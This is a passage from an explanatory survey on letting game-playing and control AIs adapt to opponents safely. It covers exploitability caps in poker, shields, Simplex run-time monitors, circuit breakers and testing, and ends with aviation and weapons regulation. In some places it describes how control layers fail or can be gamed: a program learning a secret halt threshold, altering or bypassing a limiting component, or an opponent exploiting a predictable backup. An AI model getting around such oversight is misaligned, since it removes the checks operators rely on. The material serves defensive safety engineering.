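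*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) compared versions of the program by how well they predicted human moves in 226 games and how they scored in 700 games against copies of the anchor policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor policy and scored much higher. With λ at 0.001, it played at least as well as search methods that ignored human play, and it predicted human moves far better. In this game, designers could therefore make the program much more human-like without making it weaker. Imitating people without any search is less attractive, because programs trained that way in chess, Go and Diplomacy have tended to play worse than the people they copied.

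This should also make a program's moves easier to forecast for an observer who knows how people play. But like a penalty, the method discourages unusual moves without forbidding them. If people choose a move once in a million times and it is worth one point more than the alternative, a program with λ at 0.1 chooses it about 2% of the time. If the move is worth two points more, the program chooses it almost every time.

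The method needs records of human play and can discourage good ideas that people haven't thought of. After racing against GT Sophy's lap times, the champion driver Igor Fraga said that the agent had found a way through corners that human drivers had never realised was possible. Training the agent to strongly favour human driving might have stopped it from finding this faster line, even though the line harmed nobody.

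People's habits aren't always what designers want, either. The Diplomacy tests measured how closely the program resembled human players, not whether anyone approved of its moves. In pricing, imitating people might not help customers. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors. A pricing program trained to stay close to the behavior of the most skilled managers could therefore learn to keep prices high.

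## How can the losses from adapting be capped?

In a two-player zero-sum game, designers can directly limit a program's losses from unusual moves by capping the exploitability of its strategy. Rewarding the program for playing as people do makes such moves rarer, but it doesn't limit how much the program can lose by making them.

Against the matching-pennies player who shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher that always shows heads gains an average of 0.2 a round but risks losing 1 a round. Showing heads 55% of the time cuts the gain to 0.02 and the risk to 0.1. A designer who will accept an average loss of at most 0.1 a round, even against the worst possible opponent, can therefore let the matcher show heads anywhere between 45% and 55% of the time. Game theorists call a strategy *ε-safe* if its exploitability is no more than ε, here 0.1.

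In matching pennies, the gain shrinks as fast as the risk because the game has only one decision. A poker player makes many decisions, and exploiting some of an opponent's weaknesses carries much less risk than exploiting others. A program that exploits the less risky ones can keep much of the gain while taking a small part of the risk.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

A best response exploits every weakness in its model of the opponent, whatever the risk. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how badly it can do when the model is wrong. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million recorded hands each, and computed a counter-strategy to each model. The counter-strategy to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it (a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet). But it lost between 305 and 701 a hand to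 the other six programs. A player who always folds loses 750. A program close to equilibrium beat all seven but won only 93 a hand from A60.

Their alternative is the *restricted Nash response*. They assume the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays freely, knowing the program's strategy and trying to beat it. The program then plays an equilibrium strategy of this modified game.

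In matching pennies, suppose the matcher shows heads with a probability p of at least one half. It earns 0.2(2p − 1) on average if the opponent follows the 60% model, and loses 2p − 1 if the opponent plays freely and shows tails. Its overall average is

(2p − 1)(1.2w − 1).

The second bracket is negative if w is below 5/6, or about 83%, so the matcher should toss a fair coin below that value and always show heads above it. In poker the change is more gradual, because different weaknesses become worth exploiting at different values of w.

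Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally safe strategy earns more against the opponent model than a restricted Nash response does. An earlier method searched the ε-safe strategies directly for the best one, but it needed so much computation that researchers had used it only for rock-paper-scissors. Restricted Nash responses for poker took less than a day to compute on a processor of the time.

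The weight w, which expresses confidence in the model, also implies a limit on losses. Because the program could play an equilibrium strategy instead, it departs from one only if the expected extra gain, weighted by w, makes up for the worst-case loss, weighted by 1 − w. Its exploitability is therefore at most w/(1 − w) times the expected extra gain. When w is one half, the program never risks more than the expected gain. But if the model wrongly includes a large weakness in the opponent, the expected gain is large, and the program may accept a large risk.

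### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A program can also change the limit during a match. As Damer and Gini describe it, a program following a rule that Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2015 starts with equilibrium play. If the opponent's mistakes give the program an expected profit, it can risk up to that amount trying to exploit the opponent.

In the version of matching pennies where the opponent can also forfeit a round and pay the matcher 0.5, the matcher starts with a fair coin and an allowance of zero. When the opponent forfeits, the allowance rises to 0.5, so the matcher may show heads with up to 75% probability in the next round. If the matcher uses the full 75% and the opponent shows tails, the matcher loses 0.5 on average and goes back to the fair coin. If the opponent shows heads, the allowance rises to 1 and the matcher may show heads with certainty in the next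 round. Whatever the opponent does, the matcher's expected total never falls below zero.

The allowance includes expected profit but not winnings from luck. Suppose the matcher tossed a fair coin for 100 rounds and then risked any chips it was ahead. Luck would put it ahead in almost half of its matches, and an opponent who won those chips back would gain about four chips a match on average.

In some games, the allowance can never rise. In ordinary matching pennies, every choice the opponent makes does equally well against a fair coin, so the matcher must keep tossing its coin even against somebody who always shows heads. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors. A player can gain by following the rule only in games where some mistakes do worse than correct play against an equilibrium strategy, such as forfeiting in the version of matching pennies that allows it, or folding the best possible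 hand in poker.

McCracken and Bowling had avoided this problem in 2004 by giving the program a little to risk from the start. In their method, Safe Policy Selection, the allowance grows by 1/n in round n and rises or falls with the program's expected results. If the allowance starts at zero, the 1/n increases total about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The program can therefore lose at most about 7.5 chips on average in a match of that length, compared with up to 37 for multiplicative weights.

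This also protects the matcher from an opponent who loses on purpose to teach it a habit. In the fifty-chip example, a matcher using Safe Policy Selection would still win the ten small rounds, raising its allowance to about 13 chips. In the big round it could show heads at most 63% of the time, because showing heads more often would risk more than this allowance. The opponent would finish only three chips ahead on average, instead of 40. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the opponent would gain nothing, but the matcher could never profit from a predictable opponent either.

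### Checking the worst case before changing strategy

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use a limit that doesn't depend on the opponent model. Their method, CS-RNR, calculates each new strategy's exploitability before playing it and rejects any that exceeds a limit the user sets. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. A player can face only 288 distinguishable situations, so a computer can search the whole game.

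The program starts close to equilibrium and counts the opponent's actions. For each group of similar situations, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, it compares how often the opponent folds, calls or raises with the equilibrium frequencies. Leduc has 30 such frequencies, and a program that kept checking all of them would eventually find a false weakness by chance. Li and Huang therefore use *confidence sequences*, ranges around the observed frequencies that are wide enough to remain valid however often the program checks them. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the chance that any range ever misses the true frequency is at most 5%, under some simplifying assumptions. The program treats a deviation as confirmed only when the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

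This caution makes the program slow to adapt. If an opponent in matching pennies plays heads 60% of the time, an ordinary 95% range, checked once, would typically rule out an even chance after about 92 rounds. A confidence sequence would take about 360 rounds. If the program also requires the ten-point margin, it would almost certainly never act against this player, whose habit is only ten points from even.

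The program builds a conservative model from the confirmed deviations. If the opponent should raise 10% of the time and the range for the actual rate is 25% to 35%, the model assumes 25%, the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. Where the program has confirmed no deviation, it assumes equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response to this model, using a variant of Johanson's method that applies the weight at each decision instead of once per hand.

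The program decides whether to change its weight at six set points in an 800-hand match. It starts from the current weight, lowers it if the resulting strategy is over the limit, and otherwise tries up to two higher weights. For each candidate strategy, it searches the whole game for the opponent strategy that would win the most against it. It discards the candidate if those winnings would exceed the value of the game by more than the limit. In Leduc poker, the limit was usually 0.15 chips a hand. The check took about three milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the candidate.

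The guarantee follows from this check. If no opponent can win more than 0.15 a hand on average against the strategy, neither can the actual opponent, even one who knows the strategy and has spent the match misleading the program. A wrong model of the opponent can reduce the program's profit, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit. The program uses only an approximate value of the game, so the true limit is slightly higher. Because the limit applies to each hand, an opponent could still win up to 120 chips on average over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule is stricter in this respect because it protects the expected total.

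Li and Huang tested the program against 24 scripted opponents, ten times each. Half of the opponents had one or two glaring errors, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout. The table compares CS-RNR with other ways of adapting. Gains are in chips per hand above the value of the game, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
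|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The binary gate tries out a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness. CS-RNR earned 6.2 times as much as the gate, but the gate was a weak competitor. The gate lost money to three opponents because it kept losing money on trials that never showed whether the weakness was real. CS-RNR earned only about 18% of what was possible with perfect knowledge.

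The fixed weight of 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR and also stayed within the limit, though nothing guaranteed this. In a smaller test with a fixed weight of 0.7, exploitability reached 0.248. The final check is therefore useful mainly because it makes the designer more certain of how much the program can lose, and less because it raises profits.

The simple mixture used the same opponent model as CS-RNR and played a best response to it half the time. It earned slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability was 13.6 times the limit. A best response can be extreme even when the model is close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the model predicts 51% heads, the best response is to show heads every time. Playing that response half the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise risks losing an average of 0.5 a round to earn an average of 0.01. A restricted response with a weight of 0.5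 would toss the coin every time.

Li and Huang also played the program against three adaptive opponents. One computed a best response to the program's current strategy, another pretended to have a weakness and then punished the program's response, and the third played at equilibrium for 400 hands before deviating. They audited 36,000 hands across Leduc, a ten-card version of it and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than their tolerance of 0.005 chips. This mainly tests the software, because the proof already implies the result for a correct program. The comparison without a limit is more informative. Against the opponent that pretended to have a weakness, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without a limit and 0.009 with one.

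The program was slow to confirm small deviations. In a separate test against the 12 opponents who deviated slightly throughout, it had begun to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. It could also miss large errors in rare situations. In the ten-card game, three opponents made mistakes worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation hardly ever came up. People may well change their play long before a program has this much evidence.

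### A budget for departing from a frozen policy

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program adapt sooner but limits how far it can depart from a frozen policy over a session. The method measures each departure by its KL divergence, the measure of distance that piKL uses, and subtracts it from a budget that never refills. When the budget runs out, the program plays the frozen policy for the rest of the session.

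In matching pennies with a fair coin as the frozen policy, showing heads 55% of the time uses about 0.005 of the budget each round, while always showing heads uses 0.69. A budget of 0.69 would allow one round of certain heads or about 138 rounds at 55%. Against the 60% player, the program would win 0.2 on average in the single round and 2.8 in total over the 138 rounds. Against an opponent who always shows tails, it would lose 1 in the single round and 13.8 on average over the 138 rounds. The budget limits how differently the program plays, but the possible loss still depends on how the program uses the budget.

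Hu and colleagues prove that, against any given opponent, a budget of B changes the average result of a session by at most U√(2B), where U is the most a player can win or lose in a session. For 100 one-chip rounds and a budget of 0.02, this limit is 20 chips. Adapting within that budget could lose only about two chips in this game, so the limit is much higher than it needs to be. It also covers only losses relative to the frozen policy, which may have weaknesses of its own.

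Before each departure, the program estimates how much it would lose if the departure were a mistake and how much profit it would give up later by having less budget left. The researchers tested the second estimate in sessions where the best opportunities came late. The program still had enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored future opportunities.

The program also has a shift detector, which compares the opponent's recent actions with their longer record. If the two differ too much, the program stops using what it has learned and returns to the frozen policy. The detector is meant to catch opponents who play one way until the program adapts and then change their play. Against such opponents, the program took about 12 hands to become profitable again after the change, while a program that relied on simple counts took about 42.

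In Leduc, the full program gained 0.072 a hand over the frozen policy against weak opponents and did 0.013 worse against the worst opponent tested. A plain best response gained 0.110 against the weak opponents but did 0.185 worse against its own worst opponent. The program's largest shortfall rose to 0.036 without the shift detector and to 0.051 without the budget. The researchers tested only some opponents, and a more damaging one may exist. They also calculated the exploitability of frozen snapshots of the program, which was 0.026, compared with 0.016 for the frozen policy, so adapting did make the program somewhat easier to beat.

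### Games too large to solve

Li and Huang's check works because a computer can search all of Leduc. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, so Johanson and colleagues worked in a simplified version with about 6 billion. They warn that exploitability in the full game may differ. No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is even harder. Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) notes that safe exploitation has worked in small games whose equilibria are typically known in advance, and that methods for computing equilibria don't scale to games of this size.

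In larger games, programs usually search a few moves ahead and estimate what will happen after that. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a search method of this kind that shifts between equilibrium play and exploitation and has a theoretical upper limit on exploitability. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that such strategies may not always be safe, and proposes a different definition of safety for programs that adapt during play. Because definitions differ, designers have to check which kind of loss a guarantee covers.

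Search of this kind can also miss an opponent's mistakes. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain that earlier methods assume perfect play beyond the point where the search stops. In their example, a tiny game of Battleships, each player hides a single-square ship on a board of four squares. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the best plan is to hide the ship there. An earlier method that looked only one or two opponent moves ahead did not find this plan and scored 0.25, the value of the game, while their own method scored the maximum of 1.

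The program gives each player a short list of complete strategies to choose from at the point where the search stops. For the modelled opponent, it replaces the list with the model, so it can account for mistakes the opponent will make later. The search still allows for the possibility that the opponent is playing to win, as a restricted Nash response does. On a 25-square board with more than 10^50 possible games, the program correctly hid a ship in the corner that its opponent avoided.

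The method exactly matches a restricted Nash response only if the lists contain every strategy worth considering. In a mid-sized game of Battleships, that could mean about 10^25 strategies. In Leduc, with only two strategies on its own list, the program couldn't find an unexploitable strategy even when it wasn't set to exploit its opponent. Milec and colleagues also assume that the program already has a model of the opponent, so their results don't show how safely it could learn one during a match.

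### Games where both players can lose

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that does as well as it can for itself also does the program as much harm as possible. This isn't true of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each.

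In the game of chicken, a driver who always swerves can't lose more than 1. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time, which makes sense only if the other driver wants to avoid a crash. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise in which the opponent is hostile with probability ε and otherwise acts in its own interest (ε is a probability here, not a limit on losses). A hostile driver goes straight, so if ε is above 10%, the chance of meeting a driver who goes straight is too, and swerving is always better. If ε is lower, swerving 90% of the time remains a safe equilibrium strategy. In a security game with three targets to defend, some values of ε lead to a strategy that differs from both the equilibrium and the most cautious option.

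Despite its name, a safe equilibrium doesn't keep losses below a chosen amount. A driver who sets ε at 5% and swerves 90% of the time loses 1.9 on average if the other driver is hostile. The concept applies to games with any number of players, and Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists. But computing one is at least as hard as computing an ordinary equilibrium. His exact method took about five seconds on average for three players with four choices each, and nearly eight minutes when each had five.

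Damer and Gini's own method also lets the designer set a limit. The program looks for a strategy that does well if the opponent behaves as predicted or acts in its own interest. It considers only strategies whose expected payoff never falls more than a chosen amount below the most the program can guarantee. For example, a driver in Chicken who accepts an extra loss of 0.2 can go straight at most 2.2% of the time. But the limit is useless if the opponent has a move that hurts the program equally whatever the program does. All the program's strategies then have the same worst case, so the limit rules none out.

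### Limits on averages and payoffs

All these methods limit average losses, but a single match can go much worse. A matcher that shows heads 55% of the time loses 10 chips on average over 100 rounds against an opponent who always shows tails, and it loses more than 20 in about 13% of those matches. An operator who can't accept such a loss also needs a limit on the stakes or a rule that stops the match.

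The methods also limit only the losses that the payoff measures. A poker program could stay within its limit of 0.15 chips a hand while stalling or insulting its opponent, because neither loses it any chips. In the pricing simulations, a limit on each seller's losses would not have prevented high prices, because the sellers profited from them and the programs' payoffs didn't include customers' losses.

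## Which limits hold whatever the system learns, and how are they tested?

Designers can rule out conduct that a cap on losses doesn't cover, such as stalling in a poker game, by placing a limit outside the learning program. Suppose a matching-pennies program has to send every bet through a separate component that refuses stakes above ten chips. Whatever an opponent teaches the program, it can't stake 50 chips unless it can alter or bypass the component.

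A maximum stake is easy to enforce because the component only has to check the current bet. Other limits are harder to enforce, because an action that is harmless when taken can make harm unavoidable a few moves later.

### How a shield checks each move

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a stated safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build one from the rule and a model of what can happen next. The model can be crude, since it has to include everything that might happen but not how likely each event is.

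Suppose an aircraft flown by an AI must never drop below 300 metres. In the model, the aircraft can change its rate of descent by up to 10 metres per second (m/s) every second, so levelling out from a descent of v m/s takes v²/20 metres. The aircraft is at 450 metres and descending at 40 m/s, and the shield checks one action a second.

| Proposed action | Altitude one second later | Lowest altitude if it then pulls up | Shield's decision |
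|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the descent to 30 m/s | 415 m | 370 m | Allow |
| Keep descending at 40 m/s | 410 m | 330 m | Allow |
| Dive faster, at 50 m/s | 405 m | 280 m | Replace |

None of these actions breaks the rule within the next second, but after the faster dive the aircraft couldn't level out in time. If the AI proposes that dive, the shield substitutes one of the other two actions. Suppose the aircraft then keeps descending at 40 m/s and reaches 410 metres. The shield must now slow the descent, although the aircraft is still 110 metres above the limit, because after another second at this speed it would sink to 290 metres before it could level out. A shield that waited until the aircraft reached 300 metres would let it sink to 220.

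Alshiekh and colleagues work out these decisions in advance by treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. They assume the environment will do the most damaging thing the model permits. A situation counts as safe only if the system can keep to the rule from then on, whatever the environment does. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to another safe situation and blocks the rest.

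One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

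A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. With the second method, the program may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them, in which case the shield has to stay on after training. The replacement may also be a poor move, so Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the program rank several actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

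### What a shield guarantees and when it fails

The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on what the program has learned, because the shield checks only the proposed action and the situation. Even if an opponent spent the whole match teaching the AI pilot to dive, the shield would still block any dive that would break its safety limits.

The researchers tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded programs did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster, probably because unsafe actions also lost points. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of its training.

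A shield reduces performance more when the action it forbids is useful. The racing agent from an earlier section passed 60% of the time with a nudge and 40% without, so a shield that blocked nudges would reduce its passes by a third. A shield also becomes more restrictive when engineers allow for errors in its model. To allow for damage that halves the aircraft's ability to pull up, they must assume that levelling out from 40 m/s takes 160 metres instead of 80. The shield then has to keep the aircraft 80 metres higher at that speed, even on the many flights when nothing is wrong.

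If engineers leave such damage out of the model, the guarantee doesn't cover it. An aircraft with half its normal ability to pull up would sink to 250 metres if it started pulling up at 410. When something happens that the model ruled out, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts it as a win for the shield, so the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

The accuracy of the shield's model is especially important with an opponent. In one of the grid worlds, the robot shared the space with another agent that circled the centre, and the shield had a precise model of the environment. If that model allows only circling, the shield may let the robot stand just outside the other agent's path, where that agent could hit it by leaving its circle. Designers can avoid this by modelling every move the opponent could physically make, not just its usual ones, but the shield will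 then block more of the robot's moves.

The rule can be incomplete too. A shield that forbids a racing agent to touch other cars won't stop it from forcing them off the track. Some rules are impossible to guarantee. No shield can prevent all contact if another driver is free to ram the agent, so the designers would need a rule about contact that the agent causes. That rule would have to define blame, which Sony's researchers found hard to do.

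*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which an opponent tries to catch the agent on its way to a goal. The shield assumed the worst about the opponent's moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, since it didn't have to discover how to escape by trial and error. In another test, the agent could slip into lava. The shields limited this risk, but a few accidents still happened. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training, so its score alone would have been a poor guide to its safety.

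When a shield limits risk rather than eliminating it, designers have to check whether the limit covers a single move or the whole match. If a shield allows a 0.1% risk of harm on every move and the agent always takes that much risk, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 moves is about 63%.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A shield needs a decision for every situation in its model, and a detailed model of a real machine can have too many situations to cover. Engineers often use a *Simplex architecture* instead, which they originally developed to test new controllers safely. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers call this kind of protection during operation *run-time assurance*.

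In the altitude example, the AI flies the aircraft until the monitor calculates that waiting any longer would leave too little room to level out. The backup controller then takes over and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a real example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

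The usual design requires engineers to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Before the AI acts, a monitor of this kind can calculate whether the backup would have a safe path from the resulting state. If so, the AI acts and the monitor stores the path; otherwise, the system follows the last safe path it stored. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft in each group provably avoided colliding with each other. CS-RNR applies a similar principle to poker. It checks each new strategy and, if a more ambitious one fails, keeps one that is within its loss limit.

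Like a shield, the architecture guarantees safety whatever the main controller has learned, but only if the monitor switches to the backup in time and the backup works from whatever state it takes over in. A second copy of the AI would make a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies of a learned component can share the same faults. The backup should therefore work differently from the main controller.

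The main drawback is the time spent under the weaker controller. Suppose a matcher's learned policy earns 0.2 chips a round and its backup tosses a fair coin, which earns nothing on average. If the monitor switches too readily and uses the backup in 30% of rounds, average earnings fall to 0.14 chips a round. *Synergistic Simplex* describes variants that are meant to avoid unnecessary switches by letting the two sides share information.

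A simple backup is also predictable, which could help an opponent. In a mock dogfight, a pilot who knew about the monitor could drive the other aircraft down towards its altitude limit and wait above for it to pull up. The aircraft would stay above 300 metres, as the rule requires, but it might well lose the fight. To protect against that, engineers would need to include the other pilot in the monitor's model.

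*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends giving a learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case still hold, because testing and verification before use can't anticipate everything. In our example, the monitor could compare how quickly the aircraft responds to its controls with what the model predicts. If the response is too weak, the monitor can raise the altitude at which it takes over, provided it notices before the aircraft is too low.

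### Freezing the policy during a match

Designers can also keep the system's parameters fixed while it plays, so that the network in the match is the one engineers tested. Engineers can confirm this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the parameter file before and after the match.

Freezing doesn't forbid any particular action. A frozen system with a memory may still do something in a long match that nobody saw in testing, even if engineers clear the memory before each match. Without a memory, the system loses the gains from adapting, which can be large against a weak opponent.

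A frozen system also keeps any weakness until the next update. Suppose it plays 100 matches a day and each update takes 30 days to train and test. If an opponent publishes a winning trick on the first day, players could use it against the system in about 3,000 matches before the update. Faster updates would reduce this number but leave less time to check whether the new version has a worse problem.

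### Stopping play when a measurement crosses a line

A *circuit breaker* halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. Similarly, an operator could end a match of matching pennies once the matcher has lost 20 chips. The operator doesn't need to model the opponent or understand what the matcher has learned.

If every round is worth one chip, the matcher can't lose more than 20. But if it has lost 19 and the next round is worth 50, it can finish 69 chips down. A limit on total loss therefore works properly only with a limit on each stake. Circuit breakers in markets have the same problem. They guarantee that trading stops, but the price may drop well past the threshold between one trade and the next, and keep falling after the pause.

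Circuit breakers also stop systems that are working correctly. A 20-chip loss limit would stop a matcher that tosses a fair coin in about 53% of 1,000-round matches, just through bad luck. Raising the limit to 100 chips reduces this to fewer than one match in 500, but the operator has to accept a loss five times as large. In a market, a halt also prevents people with good reasons to sell from selling. If firms each decide to stop trading, as many did on 6 May 2010, the market loses buyers too.

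An opponent who knows the threshold can stay below it. Someone who wins 19 chips in each match and then leaves never triggers the 20-chip limit, and takes 1,900 chips over 100 matches. In markets, a program that profits from halts could learn to trade in ways that cause them, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell first, which makes the halt more likely. Operators can add limits that cover longer periods or keep the exact threshold secret, though a program that reaches the threshold often enough may learn it.

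Stopping also has to be safe. A poker program can leave the table at any time, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its circuit breaker needs a backup controller that can take over.

### What 300 clean matches show

Suppose engineers play 300 independent matches against a system and it never breaks a rule. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, n matches without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such matches. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

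The 300 matches are not independent if the system keeps what it learns from one match to the next. They form one long history, and the system that starts match 301 differs from the one that started match 1. Engineers can restore a saved copy before each match, but their result then applies only to systems that operators also restore before each match.

Engineers learn less from repeated matches against the same people than from matches against new ones. Suppose 30 people play ten matches each, and whether the system fails depends entirely on who is playing. The engineers then have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of people who can make the system fail is about 10%.

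The result also applies only to opponents like those in the sample. Suppose one player in 10,000 knows a trick that always makes the system fail. A random sample of 300 players has about a 3% chance of including such a person, so the system will probably pass, and the estimate of its failure rate will be correct. But if the trick becomes public and everyone starts using it, the failure rate rises to 100% without any change in the system.

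### Searching for the worst opponent

To find out how badly a system can fail, testers have to look for opponents that make it fail. In a small game, a computer can calculate the most damaging opponent exactly. In a large game, testers can train a program to attack the system, as Wang's group did with KataGo. If the attack succeeds, it proves a weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary players would find it by chance. If it fails, the testers learn only that this attacker, with this much training, found nothing. The first patched version of KataGo, for example, defeated one attacking program but not the next.

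An adaptive system is harder to attack thoroughly, because the attacker may have to teach it something first. In the fifty-chip example, a test that ended after ten rounds would show the matcher winning every time. So testers have to let attackers play full matches, with the same range of stakes as in real use, and reward them for the total damage they do over a match rather than round by round.

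Limits outside the learner are much easier to test. Testers can replace the learning program with one that always proposes the most dangerous action. If a shield keeps to its rule under attack from both this program and the opponent, it will do so whatever the real system learns.

In the altitude example, there are three possible actions each second, so one minute of flight has 3^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^28. The number of possible histories makes adaptive players hard to test, but the shield's decision depends only on the current altitude and rate of descent. There are 5,951 combinations of altitudes from 300 to 3,000 metres, in steps of five metres, and rates of descent from 0 to 100 m/s, in steps of ten. Each combination has three possible actions, so a computer can check the shield's every decision with about 18,000 calculations.

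These calculations show that the shield is correct if the model is accurate. Engineers still need test flights to find out whether the real aircraft pulls up as quickly as the model assumes. They also need people with an incentive to break the limit, who will look for events that the model left out.

### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes a basic distinction between "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, and "learning AI", which continues to change. The agency released the roadmap in 2024, four years after EASA, the European aviation regulator, introduced its own, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024).

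Under the FAA's approach, developers can assess a learned system, which doesn't keep learning in use, before it enters service. They may collect data in use and train a better version, but every new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often they can update the system. A learning system, which keeps changing in use, produces too many versions to assess each one. The FAA says the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, and describes such systems as a subject of ongoing research. These systems may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification.

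This distinction separates retraining from parameter updates during play, but it's less clear where a frozen network with a memory belongs. Its parameters are static, as in learned AI, but its behaviour can change with each opponent. When testing such a system, developers would be wise to treat the memory's contents as part of what changes.

Rules for medical devices offer a compromise. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

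The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that doesn't normally include game programs. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider that substantially modifies one will need a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a lending program that wrongly rejects a group of applicants gets no data showing that they would have repaid, so it may go on rejecting them.

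Approval in advance works best if the provider can say how far the system may change. A matcher's plan could allow it to show heads between 45% and 55% of the time, and a regulator could calculate the worst result within that range before the first match. A plan to "improve against each opponent" would give the regulator no such range to check. An external limit can therefore help a learning system get approved, because it defines the worst permitted behaviour without listing everything the system might learn.

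### Autonomous weapons and adaptive enemies

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Not all such weapons use AI, and a weapon can be unpredictable without learning during use. But its enemies have a strong reason to search for its weaknesses.

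The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". In an earlier version, the department said that its measures would "ensure" this, and it did not limit the countermeasures to realistic and practicable ones.

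Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also closer to what tests can show, since no number of successful trials can ensure success against an enemy who adapts. The reference to realistic countermeasures is more worrying, because before 2022 a tester might well have dismissed as unrealistic an attack on KataGo by a program that loses to amateurs.

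The directive also requires limits that don't depend on how the weapon chooses its targets. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from an operator. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. Such limits still depend on accurate measurements. If an enemy feeds it a false position, for example, the weapon could leave the permitted area without detecting that it has.

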